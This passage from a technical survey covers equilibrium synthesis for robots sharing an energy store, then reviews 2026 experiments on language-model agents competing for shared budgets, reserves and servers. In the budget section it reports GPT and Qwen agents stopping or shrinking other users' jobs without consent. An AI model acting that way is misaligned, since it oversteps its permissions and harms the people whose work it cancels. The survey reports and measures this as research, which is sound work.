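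Every extra level enlarges the model. He and Parker (2026), in *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, tested a version of the radio example with three users. Raising each user's maximum energy from 10 to 15 increased the number of states from 10,591 to 33,886 and doubled the running time of the standard method to 19 minutes. The number of states grew by about the factor expected from three separate energy levels, $(16/11)^3\approx 3.1$.

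The rule for an empty battery can change the answer. In the radio model, a user without energy can't transmit. If the engineer applies this rule to the two robots' shared battery, B's only move after two charges is A's delivery. The parcel then arrives even if B is hostile, so controller synthesis succeeds where it failed before. As with private batteries, this result depends on B being unable to wait. Most real robots can stop, so a model that leaves out waiting would give a false guarantee. To reproduce the original game, the engineer has to allow moves on an empty battery, mark the battery as exhausted when they occur, and add "never exhausted" to the goal of every careful agent.

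*Efficient Energy Distribution in a Smart Grid* (2016) instead uses a class of games with weights, designed for agents that compete for a measurable resource such as energy. Some of these games always have a Nash equilibrium, in which the other agents together punish any agent that deviates.

### Likely success, low cost and uncertain models

Real robots sometimes fail, so an owner may aim for the highest probability of success rather than certainty. *Rational Verification with Quantitative Probabilistic Goals* (Hyland, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that each maximise the probability of meeting an LTL goal. The engineer asks whether some equilibrium in deterministic strategies satisfies the system objective with probability 1. No algorithm can always answer this for three agents, even if the agents take turns. An earlier proof of this kind needed nine agents.

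The problem becomes decidable, and PSPACE-complete, if the strategies have no memory or limited memory. A robot's memory is limited anyway, but a tight limit can remove good equilibria. In one example, the second agent wins with probability 0 in both memoryless equilibria, but with a little memory there is another equilibrium in which each agent wins with probability ⅓. Checking a proposed strategy profile is decidable in every version studied, so an engineer can design a profile by other means and have a program test it.

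Owners also care about efficiency. *Equilibria for Games with Combined Qualitative and Quantitative Objectives*, by Gutierrez, Murano and colleagues, studies agents that put their task first and their average cost second. A delivery robot's first priority, for instance, is to deliver its packages, and its second is to use as little fuel as possible. In the paper's warehouse example, a robot must never crash and must take each load to the exit before fetching another. It earns a point each time it reaches its loading place, so among the safe routines it prefers a fast one.

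They look for a profile in which no agent can deviate to turn failure into success, or to improve its average by $\varepsilon$ or more without giving up its task. Deciding whether such a profile exists with finite memory and meets an LTL system objective is 2EXPTIME-complete, so adding the average as a second criterion doesn't raise the complexity class. Like other long-run averages, this one doesn't replace the battery constraint. It also doesn't determine B's choice after two charges, because the average is zero whichever delivery ends the run.

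Both models assume that the engineer knows the probabilities exactly. He and Parker's extension of PRISM-games requires only a range for each. Let $\mathcal P$ be the set of all probabilities within the ranges, and $u_i(\sigma;P)$ agent $i$'s expected payoff if the true ones are $P$. A profile is a robust equilibrium if, from every state,

$$u_i(\sigma_{-i},\tau;P)-u_i(\sigma;P)\;\le\;\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every agent } i,\ \text{every strategy } \tau \text{ and every } P\in\mathcal P .$$

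Such a profile may not exist even if the game has an equilibrium for every $P$, because different profiles may be stable for different $P$. The program adds a third player, "nature", which picks the probabilities that minimize the agents' total payoff. It computes the equilibria of this larger game and discards any from which an agent could profitably deviate under some other probabilities in the range.

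On a 12 × 12 grid, where each robot had 12 moves to reach its corner, the extra test raised the computing time from 9 seconds for the ordinary equilibrium to 48 minutes for the robust one. The two robots' probabilities of success added up to 0.49 in the ordinary model. When every probability in the model could be off by 0.01, the guaranteed total fell to 0.40, because small errors accumulate over a long path.

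The ranges apply to probabilities, not to amounts of energy, but an engineer can describe an unreliable charger by giving each charge two outcomes. For example, a charge might add 1 unit of energy with a probability between 0.95 and 0.99, and nothing otherwise.

### From goals to running robots

With these tools, a project might go through six steps.

1. **Decide who owns each goal.** The engineer lists who can reprogram each robot and what that person wants from it. Robots with the same owner should count as one agent, since they can deviate together. The owners also have to say what a robot should do once its task has become impossible, because a careful robot that can't win has no reason to protect the battery.
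2. **Model the arena and the store.** The model needs every move that the real robots have, including standing still, and every way in which they can collide. The unit of energy should be small enough to separate a move that a robot can afford from one that it can't.
3. **Choose the solution concept.** If the owners will read and believe a recommendation, one good equilibrium may be enough. If they won't, every equilibrium has to be good. If they can change their software at any time, the threats need to be credible, which calls for subgame perfection.
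4. **Synthesise.** It makes sense to try controller synthesis first, because it is faster and a positive answer gives a stronger guarantee. If it fails, the program can look for an equilibrium, and then check whether all the others would be acceptable too.
5. **Give each robot its strategy.** In the construction that Gutierrez and colleagues gave in 2022, each robot stores the common plan and, for every agent that loses under it, a fixed table of punishing moves. All the robots need the same version of the plan, or they will mistake one another's normal moves for deviations.
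6. **Monitor the level and the moves.** A monitor compares each action with the plan and each battery reading with the level that the plan predicts. If the actions are right but the level is wrong, the likely cause is a leak or a faulty gauge, and punishing a robot would only make things worse.

### How much metering error the two robots can tolerate

Even if the logic is right, a small error in the energy figures can make the two-robot equilibrium fail. One charge too many makes A miss its delivery, while one too few drains the battery, so an engineer who fears a flat battery more than a late parcel should err on the side of more charges.

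Real chargers don't deliver energy in whole units. Suppose A charges $q$ units in total, while the hand-over and A's delivery still use 1 unit each and B's own delivery uses 2. The equilibrium requires $1\le q-1<2$, so $q$ can be anything from 2 up to, but not including, 3. The original solution, $q=2$, is at the bottom of this range, so any shortfall makes the delivery impossible. Charging 2.5 units leaves a margin of half a unit on either side.

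Now let every one of these amounts be wrong by up to a fraction $r$. In the worst case for A's delivery, the charger supplies only $q(1-r)$ and each move uses $1+r$. In the worst case for B's incentive, the charger supplies $q(1+r)$, the hand-over uses $1-r$ and B's own delivery uses $2(1-r)$. The equilibrium survives both cases if

$$\frac{2(1+r)}{1-r}\;\le\;q\;<\;\frac{3(1-r)}{1+r}.$$

| Possible error $r$ | Lowest safe $q$ | $q$ must stay below |
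|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 2% | 2.08 | 2.88 |
| 5% | 2.21 | 2.71 |
| 9% | 2.40 | 2.50 |
| 10% | 2.44 | 2.45 |
| 11% | none | none |

Charging 2.5 units works for errors of up to 9 percent. Beyond about 10.1 percent, no amount of charge is safe, and the engineer needs better meters or a different game. A larger difference in energy use between the two deliveries would help, for instance if B's own destination were further away.

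B's gauge also matters, because B acts on the reading. If the battery holds 1.8 units and the gauge shows 2.1, a careful B sets out on its own delivery and runs out of energy on the way. If the battery held 1.5 units, the gauge would have to read a third too high for B to make this mistake.

A's instructions can also differ in robustness. "Charge for the time that normally gives 2.5 units" and "charge until the gauge shows 2.5 units" are the same strategy in the model. On a real robot, the second corrects for a weak charger but depends on an accurate gauge. A battery that holds only 2.5 units would enforce the limit without a timer or gauge, because A could charge until it is full. But batteries lose capacity as they age, and after losing one fifth, this one would hold 2 units and leave no margin.

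### Choosing between the methods

| | Controller synthesis | Joint planning | Equilibrium synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | the engineer controls one robot, and anyone may own the others | one operator controls every robot | several owners have different goals |
| Trust | none | every robot obeys | each robot obeys unless it gains by deviating alone |
| Information about the others | which moves they can make | their moves and tasks | their moves, goals and attitudes to the store |
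| Energy figures | must not overestimate the supply | must not overestimate the supply | must be accurate in both directions |
| Model size | 2 minutes for two robots on a 20 × 20 grid | usually the largest models, since there is no opponent | 18 minutes for the same grid |

A warehouse may need all of these methods at once. Controller synthesis can rule out collisions, whatever the other owners' robots do. Each owner can plan jointly for its own fleet, so an equilibrium is needed only between the owners, for the battery or charger they share. This division also reduces the computation. If ten robots belong to two owners, a program like EVE has to consider four possible sets of winners instead of 1,024.

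## Language-model agents that share a resource

In the games so far, each agent has an exact objective and a strategy that can be written as a program. An agent built on a large language model (LLM) instead gets its goal from a user in ordinary words and chooses each action by generating text, which can include commands to software tools. Its behavior comes from training, and nobody gives it an equilibrium profile to follow. Only experiments can show whether such agents know one another's goals, respond to incentives, conserve a shared resource and carry out threats.

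### One agent for each user, or one for everyone

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) comes closest to testing the contrast between separate goals and joint planning. It uses 77 scenarios in four simulated settings where several users want more than a shared resource can supply. Each scenario was run both with a coordinator, one agent that serves every user, and with a team of agents, one per user, that could exchange messages. The experiment used up to five models: two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), two GPT models (GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra) and Qwen3.8-max. Most scenarios ran 20 times per arrangement.

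| Setting | What the users share | Users | Measure of success | Coordinator (Opus 5, Sonnet 5) | Team (Opus 5, Sonnet 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | tokens, the units of text a model produces, for one night | 4–16 | value of finished jobs, relative to the best plan | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Merge queue | machines that test code before a release | 4 | value of changes released, relative to the best plan | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
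| Clinic | a full appointment calendar | 17–52 | urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% |
| Personal assistant | a group order or booking | 4–16 | final order honours one user's explicit request | about twice the team's rate | – |

Teams that couldn't exchange messages did far worse with the computing budget, at 7 and 2 percent of the best plan.

Unlike the agents in a team, the coordinator has no single user to favour and sees every request in one place. The clinic helps to separate these effects, because patients gave all their facts in one call in half the scenarios and over several calls in the other half. With GPT-5.6-sol, the team trailed the coordinator by 36 points when the facts were spread over several calls and by only 4 when they came in one call, so most of the 36-point gap came from divided information. With Opus 5, the gap was 12 to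 14 points either way. Its agents often booked an urgent patient on a later day rather than displace a routine appointment. When the researchers told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, to act on facts from other callers and to book before ending the call, the Opus 5 team reached 95 percent and overtook its coordinator, which had no such instructions.

Messages also failed to reach agents in time. In the personal-assistant setting, the user's request was sent to the agent that placed the final order in 94 to 99 percent of completed team runs, but that agent had seen the request before placing the order in only 47 to 67 percent. In an equilibrium where each agent responds to the others' moves, every agent must have seen those moves. A simple software check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73 percent of the failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46 percent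 for a plain rerun.

### What the agents wanted

Paliskara and colleagues measured performance against the best joint plan and did not compute equilibria, so a low score doesn't by itself show that the agents were out of equilibrium. One of their budget scenarios is simple enough to check. Nadia, Viktor, Omar and Rosa have jobs that need 288 million tokens in total, but the budget is 100 million. All the jobs start automatically, and at their planned rates they use 320,000 tokens a minute, which exhausts the budget in a little over five hours. Nadia's, Viktor's and Omar's 90 jobs each need 15 hours, so none of those jobs finishes if no agent intervenes.

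Any agent can cancel any job. Nadia's agent could complete all her work, which needs 72 million tokens, by cancelling everyone else's jobs. If its only goal were to complete her jobs, a strategy profile in which every agent stays idle could not be an equilibrium.

As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 percent for GPT-5.6-sol. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about 4 to 7 times per run, Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.6 times, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. Another language model judged consent, and nobody checked its labels against human judgments.

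An engineer who took "finish my user's jobs" as each agent's objective would therefore predict the wrong behaviour for most of these models. The assumption that each agent's goals are known fails, partly because training adds scruples that no user mentioned and partly because users' requests are vague. For example, Rosa says Friday would be fine and Omar says he will accept a partial run, but neither statement translates directly into a set of winning plays.

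The researchers infer that nobody took responsibility for setting priorities. Adding a team lead raised the score at every team size, which supports this inference. But the researchers also told the lead to spend the budget where it did the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator's instructions ended with "Do your best for everyone". Some of the improvement may come from the clearer instruction.

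### Fishing grounds and energy reserves

Research on language models that share resources goes back to GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. In GovSim, a group of agents shares a lake, a pasture or a river for up to 12 months. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes the rules. The pool holds up to 100 units. Each agent privately names the amount it will take, and whatever remains doubles, up to the pool's capacity. The pool collapses if it falls below 5 units. The agents talk between harvests in the original version.

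With five agents and a full pool, each agent can take 10 units a month indefinitely, or 120 units over a year. An agent that takes everything the others leave in the first month gets 60 units and destroys the pool, so even a selfish agent has a reason not to do so early on. Yet few of the 2024 models kept the resource from collapsing. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most failures to poor reasoning about the long-term effects of harvesting. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) notes that larger commercial models avoided collapse more often.

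*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment that resembles the shared battery more closely and also compares the agents with an equilibrium. Four copies of one model act as households that share an energy reserve with a capacity of 60 kilowatt-hours. Each household needs 10 units a night and produces 7.25 by day, so together they need 11 units from the reserve. The reserve renews itself fastest when it is half full. In the harshest condition it then regains 9.17 units per round, so the households could keep it half full if each did without slightly less than half a unit.

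Each agent had instructions to keep its own household supplied and a warning that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity for the whole group. The agents had no instruction to preserve the reserve and couldn't communicate. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all kept the reserve at or very near a healthy level as long as renewal could cover demand. In the harshest condition, the agents practically emptied it within 24 rounds in 29 of 30 runs. The households then had to take energy from the public grid, more than 93 percent of it in the second half of the run, so the same agents that drained the reserve bore the consequences.

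Whether the models departed from equilibrium depends on how patient a rational agent is assumed to be. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues computed an approximate equilibrium in which each household maximises its own service and values each round at 95 percent of the one before. Under that assumption, self-interest is enough to sustain the reserve. At 90 percent, households in equilibrium drain the reserve about as far as the models did. The researchers conclude that the groups behaved like impatient optimisers, but acknowledge that poor planning, misunderstanding of renewal or failure to coordinate would produce the same behaviour. They also searched only policies that use fixed fractions of energy, and accepted a profile as an equilibrium if the best deviation they found gained no more than about 5 percent.

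The experiment is weaker evidence about careful agents. The agents knew that the reserve was finite, but an empty reserve counted as a failure only as far as it affected their own supply. More reasoning helped Gemini considerably but not the other two models. An engineer therefore can't assume that a model will treat a shared store as a careful agent would, even after a warning.

### When every copy makes the same choice

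Robots with synthesised strategies can each follow a different strategy from the same profile, but copies of one language model given the same prompt tend to make the same choice, which can leave a resource with limited capacity partly unused.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes a test with two simulated servers. Nine agents have one job each and one round left. Server A can complete six jobs and server B can complete two. The status page still lists A as out of service, but a record of a successful request shows that it has recovered. With four of the five models tested, the agents sent nearly all their requests to A, completing about six jobs and leaving B idle. With the fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, they favoured B and completed fewer than five.

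It is not an equilibrium for every agent to choose A, because an agent there succeeds with probability 6/9 but would be certain to succeed if it alone switched to B. The agents didn't see one another's choices, so each may have expected the others to spread out. An equilibrium requires agents to have correct expectations and respond to them optimally, and at least one of these conditions failed here. Claude Haiku 5.5 chose A every time, even when told how many agents were left.

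If all nine agents use the same strategy, the equilibrium is for each to choose A with probability 0.81, which completes 7.29 jobs on average. Language models are poor at randomising this way. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) uses a version of the earlier game in which one agent wins by matching and the other by differing. An opponent fitted to a model's past choices scored 16 to 56 percent more than its equilibrium payoff. When the models could use a randomiser, the opponent gained at most 14 percent.

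A source of randomness can help agents share servers too. Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a private random number without saying what it was for. GPT-6.1 Sol then completed 7.25 jobs instead of 6, and Gemini rose from about 5 to 7.25. Haiku did not use the number. When all nine agents in a group received the same number, Sol completed only 5.12 jobs, although its overall share of requests to A was almost the same as with separate numbers. Similar average choices can therefore lead to different outcomes. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about Nash distance, which measures how far observed frequencies are from the nearest equilibrium. A pair of agents can match the equilibrium frequencies and still be predictable from round to round.

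### Following a recommendation

Cooperative rational synthesis ends with a recommendation, so it matters whether a language model will follow one. In another test, Ezaki and colleagues told agents with a number below 0.22 to use B and all the others to use A. Sol and Haiku obeyed exactly, even though this rule is not quite an equilibrium, and completed 7.46 jobs on average. If the others follow the rule, an agent assigned to B is served with a probability of about 0.77, and it could raise that to 0.83 by switching to A.

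Partial instructions were less reliable. When the rule covered only the agents with low numbers and let the rest choose, Haiku's result improved, but GPT-6 Luna's fell from 6.25 jobs to 5.25 because more than half of the agents that could choose also went to B.

The merge queue is a harder test because one agent has to give up its user's goal. In the tightest scenario, four code changes need 130 minutes of machine time but the deadline is 105 minutes away, so the best plan drops the fourth. Without guidance, the Opus 5 team achieved 65 percent of the best value. When every agent knew the release manager's order of priority, it achieved 97 percent. Sonnet 5 rose only from 55 to 67 percent, but reached 95 percent when the instructions also told the owner of the last change to withdraw. The same extra instruction lowered Opus 5 to 83 percent. These figures are rough because there were only about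 five runs per scenario.

Such scores would be unlikely unless the last agent usually gave way, even though doing so gained nothing for its user. These agents behaved much as joint planning assumes. But no user in the experiment had told an agent to put its own change first regardless of the order, so the results don't show how agents would behave under more selfish instructions.

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested language models in a sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy. The winner's value was 90. One small model bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials, while another did so only once and otherwise bid between 75 and 100. Albayaydh and Zhao take this to mean that the theoretical guarantee did not carry over to the second model. However, the next-highest value was 65, so if the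 other bidders were truthful, every bid in that range won at the same price and was still a best response.

### Threats and penalties

Many of the equilibria in the earlier sections depend on punishment. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether punishment works between language models in social dilemmas such as the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. When told to maximise their own points in a single round, the five newer models almost always defected, which is the equilibrium. The premise that agents respond to their own incentives held well here, probably because the prompt stated the payoffs in numbers.

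The researchers then added mechanisms that can make cooperation a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The table shows how much of the possible gain from full cooperation the models achieved on average.

| Mechanism | Who enforces cooperation | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Binding contracts with payments | the rules of the game | 80% |
| A mediator that plays for those who delegate | the mediator | 70% |
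| Repeated play with the same partner | the players | 59% |
| New partners, with a record of their past play | the players | 32% |
| The same, with a longer chain of records | the players | 23% |

All of these can work equally well in theory, but cooperation was more common when the agents didn't have to do the punishing themselves. When they met new partners with visible records, they punished defection, defecting 80 to 100 percent of the time against a partner that had just defected. But they also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. The threat of punishment deters defection only if cooperation earns better treatment, which these agents often failed to provide. Tewolde and colleagues also used the measured payoffs to project what would happen if users kept switching to the more successful models. In that projection, the gain under repeated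 play rose to 99 percent.

Agents can also write their own penalties. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, extended GovSim so that five agents could propose laws as short programs and vote on them. The software then enforced the laws, which could cap catches, impose fines or exile a member. When fish were plentiful, groups with laws survived all 12 rounds without anyone starving in 75 percent of runs, compared with 52.5 percent for groups without laws. That difference is not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

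In the harshest version, the lake yields 28 fish a round and each agent needs 7, so the lake can feed only four of the five agents. Groups with laws survived in 2.5 percent of runs. The agents often proposed laws to exile someone, but passed only 1.6 percent of them when the preview named the victim. In a controlled replay, the same exile law passed 8 percent of the time if it took effect at once and named the victim, and 55 percent of the time if it took effect only in a later crisis.

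Exile in this game mainly reduces demand, so it tests punishment only indirectly. But the replay suggests that agents accept a harsh rule more readily before they know whom it will affect. An engineer who needs a credible threat could have the agents agree to it in advance and let software carry it out, just as a fixed program makes the courier's threat credible.

Rehm also found that one sentence in the prompt could raise the rate at which agents voted for their own removal from 2.5 to 91 percent. Payoffs that shift this much with wording are hard to use in an equilibrium calculation.

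### From simulations to deployed agents

All these results come from simulations, and small changes in presentation can reverse them. In one of Ezaki and colleagues' tests, agents had to decide whether to try a server that might have recovered. Haiku tried it in 1.4 percent of decisions when the status report listed the capacities with a single observation time, and in 99.3 percent when a longer report listed the same capacities with a separate time for each server. Results also varied under identical conditions. Without the success record, Haiku chose A in 26 percent of decisions in one set of trials and 45 percent in another.

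Except in *CoopEval*, every group described here consisted of copies of one model, whereas agents with different owners will often run on different models. Using copies of one model probably makes crowding worse, but it may also make it easier for agents to predict each other. The users are also simulated, and language models helped write the scenarios in *Worse Together*. But its agents used realistic tools, including a code repository and a job scheduler, so it is a better guide to how agents would behave with office software than a fishing game is.

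Simulations of this kind can show that a failure is possible with a given model and a plausible prompt, but not how often it will happen in a real clinic or warehouse. To measure that rate, an engineer has to run the actual agents, with their real instructions, on the actual resource, and repeat the test whenever an owner changes the model or the prompt.
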